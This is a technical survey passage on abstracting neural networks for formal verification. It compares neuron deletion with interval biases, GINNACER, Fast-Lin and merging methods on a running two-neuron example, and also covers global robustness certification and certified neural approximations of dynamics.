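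The recommended way to find the coefficients is least squares. In the running example, the multiple of the first neuron that best fits the second on the four test points is 5/35 = 1/7. The network becomes (1 + 3/7)·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), which returns about 7.1, 4.3, 1.4 and 0. The true values are 8, 3, 1 and 0, so the largest error falls from 12 to 1.3.

For a network with L layers, Chau and colleagues bound the output error by

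b·(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), where a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε

Here λ is an upper bound on the slope of the activation functions (1 for the ReLU), ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, ε is the largest replacement error, and η bounds the weight that the replacements add. The paper calls this an over-approximation guarantee, but it again holds only for the inputs in X. On test images, the replacement errors of some neurons exceeded the largest error on the training data, although typical errors were much smaller.

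We could turn such a replacement into an interval abstraction by bounding its error over the whole domain. On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 4, the second neuron minus one seventh of the first lies between −6/7, at (4, 2), and 20/7, at (4, 0). Multiplying by the outgoing weight of 3 gives

f(x₁, x₂) ∈ 10/7·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + [−18/7, 60/7]

The margin is 78/7, or about 11.1. We had to consider both neurons together to find it. Interval propagation bounds them separately and gives [0, 4] − [0, 8]/7 = [−8/7, 4] for the difference, which raises the margin to about 15.4. With separate bounds, deleting the second neuron without a replacement is better here, because the margin is then 3·4 = 12.

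### Adding the ranges of removed neurons to the next bias

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) delete neurons in this way but use proven ranges instead of measured values. Their method, which is part of the MATLAB verification toolbox CORA, starts from a set P of inputs and treats each hidden layer as follows.

1. Compute an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] that contains the value of each neuron i for every input in P. One step of interval propagation from bounds on the previous layer is enough.
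2. Choose a group B of neurons whose intervals all lie within a tolerance δ of the same value y.
3. Delete the neurons in B, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.
4. For each neuron in the next layer, multiply the interval of each deleted neuron by its original outgoing weight wᵢ and add the results to the bias:

new bias = b + Σ wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ], summed over the neurons i in B

Only the biases become intervals, while the remaining weights stay ordinary numbers. Most verifiers can handle an interval bias by treating it as an extra input that varies within the interval.

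The construction is sound. For any input in P, the true value vᵢ of a deleted neuron lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], so its contribution wᵢvᵢ lies in wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ]. The other neurons contribute as before, so the next layer's true weighted sums lie in the sets that the reduced network computes. The activation function preserves this containment. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which uses the construction to explain classifications, extends the argument layer by layer to the whole network.

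The order of multiplying and adding matters. Suppose two deleted neurons each range over [0, 1] and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Multiplying each interval by its own weight gives [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. Adding the weights first, as DeepAbstract does, would give a total weight of zero, and the error would disappear from the calculation.

The proof doesn't use the tolerance δ or the similarity between neurons, so we could delete any group. Deleting neuron i widens the interval of a weighted sum in the next layer by |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), which is at most 2δ|wᵢ|. Two neurons with narrow intervals around 0.2 and 0.9 are therefore as suitable for deletion as two with narrow intervals around 0.2.

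The proof also doesn't require non-negative values, because no merged neuron has to represent several others. The construction works for negative inputs without an extra layer, and it works for sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU networks. Ladner and Althoff often choose y from the values at which an activation function levels off: 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for the ReLU. For a ReLU with δ = 0, the method deletes only neurons that are inactive throughout P, so it adds no error.

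Users can specify the fraction of neurons to keep, and the tool finds a suitable δ by binary search. If the reduced network is too coarse to prove the property, the tool keeps a larger fraction and tries again, until it reaches the original network.

### An example with five hidden neurons

In a 2025 paper on proofs for abstracted networks, Elboher and colleagues apply the construction to a network with four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. Three inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the fourth is exactly 1. The property requires the output to be nonnegative.

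| Hidden neuron | Range | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | 1 | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 0] | 1 | [0, 0] |
| 3 | [0.09, 0.11] | −5 | [−0.55, −0.45] |
| 4 | [0.18, 0.22] | −5 | [−1.1, −0.9] |
| 5 | [1.4, 2] | 1 | [1.4, 2] |

They delete the first three neurons, whose ranges are all close to zero. This changes the output's bias from 0 to [−0.55, −0.45]. When all four inputs are 1, the remaining neurons have the values 0.2 and 1.7, so the reduced network returns

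−5·0.2 + 1.7 + [−0.55, −0.45] = [0.15, 0.25]

The original output is 0.2, which lies in this interval.

For the whole input set, the contributions in the table add up to an output range of [−0.25, 0.65]. The paper gives [−0.05, 0.45], which is an arithmetic error. Both ranges include negative numbers, so neither proves the property. The error is more serious where the paper uses [−0.05, 0.45] as the bias interval in its instructions for encoding the reduced network. When all inputs are 1, adding this interval to the two remaining neurons would give [0.65, 1.15], which excludes the true output. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

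### The running example on a square

On the square where both inputs of the running example run from 0 to 4, the first neuron ranges over [0, 8] and the second over [0, 4]. Deleting the second, whose outgoing weight is 3, gives

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + [0, 12]

If we delete the first neuron instead, we get 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + [0, 8].

| Input | f | Second neuron deleted | First neuron deleted | Both deleted | Split by sign |
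|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | [5, 17] | [3, 11] | [0, 20] | [4, 20] |
| (2, 1) | 3 | [3, 15] | [0, 8] | [0, 20] | [0, 12] |
| (1, 1) | 1 | [1, 13] | [0, 8] | [0, 20] | [0, 4] |
| (1, 2) | 0 | [0, 12] | [0, 8] | [0, 20] | [0, 0] |

Deleting the first neuron gives a margin of 8, while deleting the second gives 12. A rule based only on δ would still delete the second neuron first, because its range is narrower and the rule ignores outgoing weights.

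The margins are the same at every input because the method replaces each deleted neuron with a constant interval. An earlier abstraction kept the same ReLU but bounded the second neuron by 0 and x₁, which gave a margin of 3x₁. That margin is at most 12 on this square and only 3 at (1, 2).

Deleting both neurons gives the same interval as propagating the whole square through the network. Restoring either neuron narrows the intervals. Choosing a new group to delete could loosen one of the bounds, so *Explaining, Fast and Slow* refines by restoring neurons from the deleted group.

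### The domain of validity

The intervals are valid only on P, so the result is global only if P is the whole declared domain. For example, at (10, 0), outside the square, f is 50, but the abstraction without the second neuron gives 20 + [0, 12] = [20, 32].

Enlarging P widens the ranges. If both inputs run from 0 to s, the second neuron ranges over [0, s], and deleting it gives a margin of 3s at every input. On the full quadrant, the neuron's output has no upper limit, so no finite interval can replace it. With a bounded activation function, the construction works even on an unbounded domain. If both neurons in the example used the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, deleting the second would add [0, 3] to the output for every input.

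When P is small, deleting a neuron can add little or no error. For inputs within 0.3 of (1, 2) in each coordinate, the second neuron is always inactive, so ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) alone gives the exact output. The same pruned network was too low by 3 at (3, 1). Within 0.3 of (3, 1), the second neuron lies in [0.1, 1.9], and deleting it gives a margin of 5.4.

Ladner and Althoff's experiments show the same dependence on P. They tested a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons on images of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 0.005, the reduced network kept 29% of the neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.001, 35% for up to 0.002, and 56% for up to 0.005. Verification succeeded on the reduced network for every image where it succeeded on the original. These changes are tiny compared with each pixel's full range of 0 to 1, so the results do not show that a global version could delete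 many neurons without large margins.

In image networks, the method also benefits from neighbouring pixels having similar colours. For one picture of a truck, 21 groups were enough to cover all 3,072 colour values, even when each value could change slightly. Over the whole domain, every colour value ranges from 0 to 1, so this similarity disappears. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that such patterns can be found only by considering a specific set of inputs.

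A reduced network remains valid for every subset of P, so it can sometimes be reused. On an ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network once and reused it for all the smaller boxes that the verifier split the input set into. The reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. In another test, where a network controlled a four-rotor drone, they built the reduced network for a set 1.5 times as large as the drone's set of possible states at that moment, and could use it in 60% of the remaining control steps. Whenever the possible states left that larger set, the tool had to return to the original network.

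### Comparison with merging by weights

The merging rules that use only weights need no upper limit on the inputs, and in the running example their intervals are narrow near the origin. At (0.1, 0.1), sign-splitting gives [0, 0.4], while deleting the second neuron on the square gives [0.1, 12.1]. At the far corner, (4, 0), deletion gives the narrower interval, [8, 20], while sign-splitting gives [16, 32]. The true output there is 20.

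Chau and colleagues make a similar comparison with the relaxed merging in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, which allows small differences between neurons' weights. The error bound for this merging grows with the size of the input. Chau and colleagues consider the dependence on a specific input a drawback, but it also lets the bound apply to inputs outside any data set.

If the domain is bounded and the neuron ranges come from interval propagation over all of it, a network with deleted neurons never gives a wider output interval than that propagation. This is because, at any input, each remaining neuron's interval lies within its range and each deleted neuron contributes exactly its range. Merging neurons by their weights has no such limit. Ladner and Althoff cite a method with interval weights that shrinks ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons but gives output sets with a radius of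 up to 10¹⁷.

The limit is useful only if interval propagation is reasonably tight. Szász and Bánhelyi showed through measurements that it often isn't in deep networks. Ladner and Althoff's construction works with any sound ranges, so a global version could use linear bounds instead. But even with exact ranges, removing a neuron whose value varies greatly across the domain would leave a wide interval in its place.

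## How tight and how costly the methods are

The table below compares the intervals for the running example. GINNACER uses the centroid (3, 1). The error-interval method deletes the first neuron. Both the error-interval method and Fast-Lin start from the square [0, 4]², where each input runs from 0 to 4.

| Method | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Valid outside [0, 4]²? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
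| True output | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Interval weights | [2, 30] | [0, 18] | [0, 6] | [0, 0] | Yes, on the whole quadrant |
| Sign classes | [4, 20] | [0, 12] | [0, 4] | [0, 0] | Yes, on the whole quadrant |
| Exact at centroid (GINNACER) | [8, 8] | [3, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−9, 3] | Yes, on the whole quadrant |
| Error interval | [3, 11] | [0, 8] | [0, 8] | [0, 8] | No |
| Fast-Lin | [13/3, 15] | [2, 38/3] | [−1/3, 31/3] | [−3, 23/3] | No |

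No method gives the narrowest interval at every point. GINNACER is exact at (3, 1) and (2, 1), while the two merging methods are exact at (1, 2). At (1, 1), GINNACER and the sign classes both have a margin of 4.

The order changes if we compare the largest margin anywhere on the square, which is 8 for the error interval, 10.7 for Fast-Lin, 24 for the sign classes, 32 for GINNACER and 40 for interval weights. The error interval has the smallest largest margin even though it is not the narrowest at any of the four test points.

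A network with one hidden layer of two neurons can't show how margins compound with depth, so we need measurements on larger networks. The GINNACER paper has the most direct comparison of global methods.

### The GINNACER experiments

Manino and colleagues compared GINNACER with interval weights, sign classes and Fast-Lin on four networks.

| Network | Task | Size | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (one of the 45) | Collision avoidance | 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons | Centre of the inputs for two standard safety properties |
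| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 6 layers of 256 neurons | A random image |
| ToyADMOS | Detecting anomalies in machine sounds | 4 layers of 128 neurons, one of 8, then 4 of 128 | A random sound sample |
| Visual Wake Words | Detecting people in photographs | 16 layers with up to 4,608 neurons | A random photograph |

ToyADMOS is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Its eight-neuron layer is the bottleneck through which all the information must pass.

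For each network, they placed a cube around the centroid, letting each input differ from its central value by up to δ. They sampled 10,000 points on the surface of the cube, computed the interval at each point and recorded the largest margin. They then repeated this for larger values of δ.

The three global methods used the same abstraction for every cube, while Fast-Lin computed new bounds for each one. In each layer, both merging methods kept as many neurons as GINNACER kept ReLUs, or the next larger possible number if they couldn't match it exactly.

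Interval weights and sign classes produced extremely large margins. GINNACER's margins were several orders of magnitude smaller, even far from the centroid. They were similar to Fast-Lin's overall and smaller near the centroid. But on the larger layers of the Visual Wake Words network, Fast-Lin had the smallest margins far from the centroid. Manino and colleagues added this network, the clearest case of Fast-Lin outperforming GINNACER, in the revised version of the paper.

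The merging methods can have large margins even when they keep many neurons, as they did on the paper's small demonstration network, which was trained on 201 points of a smooth curve. All three global abstractions kept half of the network's 128 ReLUs, with the same number in each layer. The merging methods' bounds were still so wide that Manino and colleagues plotted them on a separate scale from GINNACER's.

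### The same test on the running example

We can repeat the cube test on the running example and calculate the worst margins exactly. The squares are centred on (3, 1), and δ goes up to 1, where the square reaches the edge of the quadrant.

| Method | δ = 0 | δ = 1/3 | δ = 1/2 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval weights | 28 | 32 | 34 | 40 |
| Sign classes | 16 | 18.7 | 20 | 24 |
| GINNACER | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
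| Fast-Lin, recomputed for each square | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 |

The merging methods already have large margins at the centre. GINNACER's margin stays at zero until δ reaches 1/3, then rises by 12 per unit of δ. The margin from interval weights rises at the same rate, and the margin from the sign classes rises by 8 per unit. At δ = 1, GINNACER's margin is still a third of the margin from the sign classes.

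On the whole square [0, 4]², the order of these two methods is reversed. GINNACER's margin reaches 32 at (0, 4), far from its centroid, while the sign classes' margin never exceeds 24. A test on small cubes around the centroid therefore measures GINNACER where it is designed to be tight. In deep networks, the merging methods' margins compound through every layer, so the reversal may not occur there, and in the experiments GINNACER was ahead at every distance tested. But the experiments used only one centroid per network, which is a small sample, and measured margins for only one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

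### How close the samples come to the worst case

The largest margin among 10,000 points can be smaller than the true maximum, by an amount that depends on the method and the number of inputs.

Fast-Lin's upper and lower bounds are parallel, so the margin between them is the same everywhere in the cube, and measuring it at a single point gives the worst case with no sampling error. The published curves therefore compare Fast-Lin's exact worst case with a value for GINNACER that may be too low.

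If no input changes sign inside the cube, GINNACER's margin is largest at a corner. The upper bound is a convex function of the input, because each layer builds it from affine functions using ReLUs, sums and positive weights. The lower bound is concave for the same reason. The margin is the upper bound minus the lower bound, so it is convex, and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner.

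An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the cube has 32 corners. If any inputs change sign within the cube, we can cut it at zero along each of them, and the resulting pieces have at most 3⁵ = 243 distinct corners. Evaluating GINNACER at these corners would have given the exact worst margin with far fewer than 10,000 evaluations.

A cube around a digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and random points in the cube are far from most of them. Suppose the margin were max(0, s), where s is the sum of the changes to all 784 pixels. At the corner where every pixel rises by δ, the margin would be 784δ. But at a random point most of the changes cancel, and the largest margin among 10,000 random points would be around 60δ, less than a tenth of the true maximum. Real margins depend on the pixels in more complicated ways, so this example only shows how large the error could be.

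Another experiment in the paper shows some sampling error directly. Manino and colleagues left the first few layers unchanged and abstracted only the rest, which should never increase the worst margin. The measured margin did increase at a few points, which they attribute to the independent random samples.

Sampling error can also lower the margins measured for the two merging methods, so it does not obviously explain GINNACER's lead over them. Sampling error matters more for the claim that GINNACER is on a par with Fast-Lin.

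### How strong the rival methods were

Manino and colleagues say that their version of Fast-Lin computes neuron ranges by interval propagation. The original algorithm by Weng and colleagues computes them from linear bounds, which can give far narrower ranges in deep networks. If the experiments used interval propagation, they tested a weaker method than the original.

This could affect the finding that GINNACER is tighter near the centroid. If all of GINNACER's shared sums stay at or below zero throughout a cube, GINNACER is exact there and no neuron switches between active and inactive. The original Fast-Lin would also be exact, because its linear bounds would show that no neuron switches. With plain intervals, Fast-Lin might treat some neurons as undecided and return a nonzero margin. GINNACER can therefore be tighter than the original Fast-Lin only in cubes that extend beyond the region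 where GINNACER is exact.

The comparison also used a weak version of interval weights, because the experiments merged random pairs of neurons. In the ACAS Xu experiment by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, the upper bound varied by a factor of about two between random partitions of the same size. This variation is small compared with a difference of several orders of magnitude, but a partition that groups similar neurons could give a tighter bound than any of the random ones.

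The experiments evaluated the interval networks with interval arithmetic. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's optimisation method is slower but could give tighter bounds on the same merged network. The comparison also leaves out the octagons and polyhedra that Sotoudeh and Thakur allow in place of intervals.

Abstract networks produced by different global methods can differ in size even when they have the same number of ReLUs. A GINNACER layer passes on a separate interval for every original neuron, whereas a merged layer with ten neurons passes on only ten values. GINNACER therefore keeps more information for the same number of ReLUs, which is an advantage if the aim is to reduce case splitting, but not if it is to shrink the network.

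Fast-Lin is at the other extreme, since its bounds contain no ReLUs. Where its margins match GINNACER's on a small region, it gives the simpler description of the network. GINNACER's extra ReLUs keep its bounds valid outside that region.

### Margins and proofs

Manino and colleagues deliberately measured the abstractions apart from any application. This separates the quality of the bounds from the strengths of a particular verifier, but a smaller margin does not always let a verifier prove more.

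At (1, 2) in the running example, GINNACER gives [−9, 3] and the error interval gives [0, 8]. GINNACER has the larger margin, 12 against 8, but it proves that the output at this input is at most 3.5, which the error interval does not. GINNACER's interval is loose on the lower side, which doesn't affect this property.

The experiments do not measure how many properties each method can prove or how long a solver takes on the abstract networks. The earlier results for sign classes with Marabou measure both, but they do not cover GINNACER. A 1,000-fold difference in the margin could affect whether many properties can be proved, or affect none, depending on their thresholds.

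### The time to build an abstraction

Manino and colleagues built each abstraction 13 times, and the construction times differed by several orders of magnitude. Fast-Lin was the fastest overall because it handles each neuron separately, whereas the global methods compare pairs of neurons to decide which to merge. Among the global methods, interval weights were generally the fastest, followed by GINNACER.

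The sign-class method was the slowest because its greedy procedure searches for the pair of neurons whose merger causes the smallest error. Splitting a layer of 4,608 neurons can produce four classes of 4,608 neurons each, with about 10.6 million pairs per class, so the procedure may have to compare more than 42 million pairs before the first merge. The other two global methods do not need this search.

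In these timings, Fast-Lin is faster when there is only one region to analyse. With many regions, a global abstraction can save time because it can be reused, although GINNACER loses part of this advantage if the regions are far apart.

### The time to evaluate an abstraction

Every abstract network took longer to evaluate than the original. The table gives the average time for one input, in milliseconds.

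| Method | ACAS Xu | MNIST | ToyADMOS | Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.099 | 4.78 | 5.50 | 12.5 |
| GINNACER | 0.775 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 13.7 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.368 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 52.3 |
| Interval weights | 0.759 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 246 |
| Sign classes | 10.9 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 1,270 |

GINNACER took 4.3 times as long to run as the original network on MNIST and 4.9 times as long on ToyADMOS. Counting multiplications gives similar figures. For a layer with m inputs and n neurons, the original network needs n·m multiplications. With h shared ReLUs, GINNACER's formulas need (4n + 2h)·m if they use full matrices, because they multiply both ends of every input interval by the positive and negative parts of the weights. Since h is at most n, this is between four and six times as many.

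The ACAS Xu network took 7.9 times as long, perhaps because fixed overheads matter more when the calculation takes less than a millisecond. The Visual Wake Words network took only 1.1 times as long. It is convolutional, so each neuron receives only a small part of the previous layer's output, and most entries in the weight matrices are zero. Code that skips these zeros needs far fewer multiplications, which could explain the small increase.

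Manino and colleagues say the sign-class abstraction appears to be the slowest, because it can quadruple the number of neurons. In their measurements, it was the slowest on ACAS Xu and Visual Wake Words, where it took about 100 times as long as the original. But on MNIST and ToyADMOS, interval weights took about twice as long as sign classes.

Small differences between the times in the table may not mean much. For every average below 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation was about as large as the average. Random variation should largely cancel over the 13,000 runs behind each average, but the code was optimised for building the abstractions rather than evaluating them. The abstractions' practical value depends more on whether they save a solver more time than they take to build.

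### How many ReLUs remain

GINNACER's test at the centroid limits how many neurons can share a ReLU. To measure this limit, Manino and colleagues built abstractions for ten centroids in each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and for 1,000 in each of the other networks. The fraction of ReLUs that remained varied greatly between networks, layers and centroids in the same network, so a single compression figure would be misleading.

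Manino and colleagues suggest that layers with few outputs keep a larger share of their ReLUs. Their examples are the last layers of the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, which have five and ten outputs, and the bottleneck of the ToyADMOS autoencoder. But they define the output layer as linear, so the first two examples have no ReLUs to remove. Only the autoencoder's bottleneck directly supports the idea, which they say needs further analysis.

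The reduction was greater on the large layers of the Visual Wake Words network. The paper suggests this is because the weight matrices contain many zeros and therefore have low rank, so that many rows are combinations of others. But a matrix with many zeros need not have low rank. The identity matrix, for example, has only one nonzero entry in each row, and none of its rows is a combination of the others.

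Zeros can also make merging harder. Suppose two neurons have the sums −x₁ + 0.5x₂ and −x₃ + 0.5x₄, so each has a weight of zero on the other's inputs. Taking the larger weight on each input replaces both negative weights with zero and leaves 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₄. Without a bias, the two neurons can share a ReLU only if x₂ and x₄ are both zero at the centroid. So the large reduction probably also depends on how many neurons are inactive at the centroid, or on negative biases that keep the shared sums below zero.

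### Later work

In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, a talk on verifying AI systems, Manino (2023) calls the error bounds of the two merging methods "huge". Manino presents GINNACER as better than these methods and competitive with local ones, but questions whether that is enough. Manino concludes that simple merging rules are limited and that better methods will have to reason about several layers together. GINNACER aligns its layers at the centroid but still chooses the groups one layer at a time.

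In *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent*, Mukhopadhyay, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) propose a method that may produce tighter abstractions than earlier methods, because it can express more general ones. It describes the abstract network with continuous parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent. They argue that existing refinement methods explore only some of the possible abstractions and can make a series of poor choices, because each step uses information from a single spurious counterexample.

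Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say this keeps the search from being restricted to suboptimal abstractions. But gradient descent can settle on a local optimum, so a wider choice does not guarantee the best abstraction. A comparison with GINNACER at equal numbers of ReLUs would show how much the wider choice helps.

More recent projects do not measure global margins, because Elboher and colleagues' 2025 work on proofs and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* both build their abstractions for a particular set of inputs. There appears to be no published replication of the GINNACER experiments, although Manino and colleagues have released the data, the networks and the code, including their versions of the rival methods. Others could use these to test more centroids, evaluate the corners of the ACAS Xu cubes and replace the random merging with a better rule.

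## What global bounds contribute to certification

Certifying a network means proving that it has a stated property, such as an output that never exceeds a limit c on a set P of inputs. With an abstraction, the proof is a chain of two inequalities:

f(x) ≤ upper(x) ≤ c, for every x in P

The abstraction guarantees the left inequality throughout its domain of validity, so a verifier only has to prove the right one, which involves a simpler function. A global abstraction can save work when the limit or the set P changes, because only the right inequality changes with them.

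If the right inequality fails at some input, f(x) may lie on either side of c there. But if lower(x) exceeds c at an allowed input, the original network violates the limit at that input.

The GINNACER abstraction of the running example with centroid (3, 1) can produce all three outcomes. Its bounds are

[5x₁ − 7x₂, 5x₁ − 7x₂ + 4·ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)]

On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 3, the upper bound is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 0, 15, 3 and 6, which proves that f never exceeds 15. This is the exact maximum of f, even though the margin at (0, 3) is 24. If the limit is 7, the lower bound of 8 at (3, 1) proves that f violates it. The bounds are inconclusive if x₁ runs from 0 to 1, x₂ runs from 1 to 2, and the limit is 2. The upper bound then reaches 3 and the lower bound is always negative, so they can't show whether f stays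 within the limit, although it never exceeds 1 there.

### Properties that need the whole domain

Properties differ in how much of the domain they cover and in how many inputs they compare at once.

| Property | Where it must hold | Inputs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Whole domain | One at a time |
| Monotonicity: raising an input never lowers the output | Whole domain | Two |
| Global robustness: a small input change never changes the output much | Whole domain | Two |
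| Local robustness | Neighbourhood of a chosen input | The chosen input and its neighbours |
| ACAS Xu advice for one kind of encounter | Part of the domain | One at a time |

An interval abstraction is best suited to output limits, because both the limits and the abstraction's bounds apply to each input separately. Monotonicity also has a local version, which compares a chosen input only with shifted copies of itself.

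Ordinary verifiers can already answer some questions about a network's whole input domain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems. Each certificate is a network that must satisfy two conditions at every state of a system with only two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerns output limits on the whole square [−2, 2]², and several tools answered all 32 of its questions. A third tests monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to each of the 50 properties. With so few input variables, a verifier can search the whole domain without a global abstraction.

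### Why global robustness needs two copies of the network

A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust if changing each input by at most δ, from any point in the domain, changes the output by at most ε. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classifies this as a relational property, which concerns pairs of arbitrary inputs and so cannot be expressed as local robustness.

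An interval abstraction gives only a weak bound on the change between x and a nearby input x̂:

f(x̂) − f(x) ≤ upper(x̂) − lower(x)

If x̂ equals x, the true change is zero but the right-hand side is the margin. The intervals therefore can't prove any ε smaller than the largest margin. A better calculation from the same intervals wouldn't help, because they also contain functions that rise from the lower bound to the upper bound over a tiny distance.

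In the running example on the square from 0 to 4, deleting the first neuron gives the abstraction 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + [0, 8]. With δ = 0.1, the sum x₁ − 2x₂ changes by at most 0.3, so the intervals prove ε = 0.9 + 8 = 8.9. The true value is 1.2, which occurs when both neurons are active, x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1.

We can find this value by tracking differences instead of ranges. Each neuron's weighted sum changes by at most 0.3. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.3 + 3·0.3 = 1.2. This argument holds on the whole quadrant because it doesn't depend on an upper limit on the inputs.

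In deeper networks, the looseness of the bounds from this simple calculation compounds from layer to layer, as interval widths do in interval propagation. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, therefore combine difference tracking with optimisation. Katz and colleagues had connected two copies of a network only at the inputs and outputs. The new encoding also connects each hidden neuron to its counterpart in the other copy through a variable for their difference.

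Their example shows why these connections matter. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and δ is 0.1.

- The exact output change is at most 0.2.
- Without hidden connections, a layer-by-layer analysis knows only that each hidden neuron lies in [0, 1.5] in both copies. The outputs then lie in [0, 1.5], so they could differ by 1.5.
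- With the connections, each hidden neuron differs from its twin by at most 0.15, so the outputs differ by at most 0.3.

The bound is still loose because the two hidden differences cannot reach their extremes at the same time. The first neuron rises by 0.15 only if both inputs rise, but the second falls by 0.15 only if x₂ falls.

The full method works through the network one neuron at a time, taking a subnetwork of the last two or three layers up to that neuron and solving an optimisation problem for the neuron's range and its difference range. It uses linear bounds for most ReLUs and an exact encoding for those with the loosest bounds. If a weighted sum changes by Δ, the ReLU's output changes by an amount between 0 and Δ, whatever the original sum was, so the linear bounds on the difference stay tight over a large domain.

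| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Interleaved encoding | True ε | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | Over 24 hours | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | Over 24 hours | Over 24 hours | 50 s | At least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 5,824 | No result | No result | 3.5 hours | At least 0.519 | 1.521 |

The first three networks predict fuel consumption and the last recognises handwritten digits. Where the true ε is unknown, the table gives the largest change that an attack found on the data. The certified value for the largest network is almost three times that change, but some of this gap may come from the attack missing larger changes.

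Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that estimates its distance from the car ahead with a camera and a network. They proved that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, giving 0.1298, and calculated that the car stays safe if the total error is below 0.14. But the 0.0730 is the largest error on a data set, not a proven bound, so the safety proof depends on the network never doing worse on other images.

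The later paper *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also relates two copies, encoding an arbitrary input and its perturbed copy as one mixed-integer program with constraints that link their variables. For classifiers, global robustness needs an exception, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based global robustness therefore requires a stable class only for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), earlier verifiers for this version could handle at most tens of neurons, while local tools handle thousands. The paper's own method outperforms those earlier verifiers. The limit of tens of neurons is consistent with the 5,824 neurons above because Wang and colleagues bound changes in the output, not changes of class.

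### Replacing a system with a network and an error bound

In a control loop, the object to simplify may be the physical system rather than the controller. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, train a network N to imitate a system f and then prove that every output of N is within ε of the true value on a bounded domain. If the system moves from state x to f(x) at each step, its next state is always

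N(x) + d, where every entry of d is between −ε and ε

This is an interval abstraction with a constant margin of 2ε. If engineers analyse the network and treat d as an unknown disturbance, any safety proof also covers the real system, provided the proof shows that the system stays within the domain. Over many steps, the disturbances can add up and grow, as margins do from layer to layer.

To certify ε, the method splits the domain into boxes and replaces f in each box with a linear function plus a proven error range. Marabou then searches the box for an input where N could be more than ε away from f. If it finds one, the method evaluates f at that input. If N really is more than ε away from f, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the box and tries again.

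On nine systems, this method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons in 3 to 193 seconds. An earlier method, based on a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, ran for more than an hour on seven of them.

Mathiesen and colleagues also used the method to compress a network, so it can be compared directly with the merging methods. The original network has 5,120 hidden neurons and predicts the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. They trained a network with 640 hidden neurons to imitate the original and certified an error of at most 0.6 on the whole bounded domain. The proof took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. Training can give the small network any weights, while merging derives them from the original by a fixed rule. But merging gives a sound bound without a search, whereas the number of boxes in their method can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

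Another of their tests shows why a low average error is not enough. A network that predicts 50 future states had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. The method certified an error of at most 0.1 on 97.2% of the domain but found 1,955 counterexamples.

VNN-COMP 2026 includes the opposite replacement, where a simple model replaces a network controller. One benchmark uses linear functions to approximate a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each function is valid in its own region, with a fixed allowance for error. Verifiers have to check that the network stays within these bounds, which is the containment condition for an interval abstraction. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, finding 59 of the bounds valid and one violated, so skipping even one region could have left the abstraction unsound.

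### Two certificates and a rule that joins them

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network, but a report of no violation is only as reliable as the verifier. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou's proofs have a branch for every case split, so they can be very large.

The framework that Elboher and colleagues proposed in 2025 divides such a proof into two certificates:

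1. **Property certificate:** for every input in P, the abstract network's output set contains no bad output.
2. **Containment certificate:** for every input in P, the abstract network's output set contains the original output.

A final rule establishes that the original network has no bad output on P. The framework first runs the verifier without producing proofs, and generates the certificates only if the verifier finds no violation. If a counterexample is spurious or a certificate fails, the framework refines the abstraction and repeats these steps.

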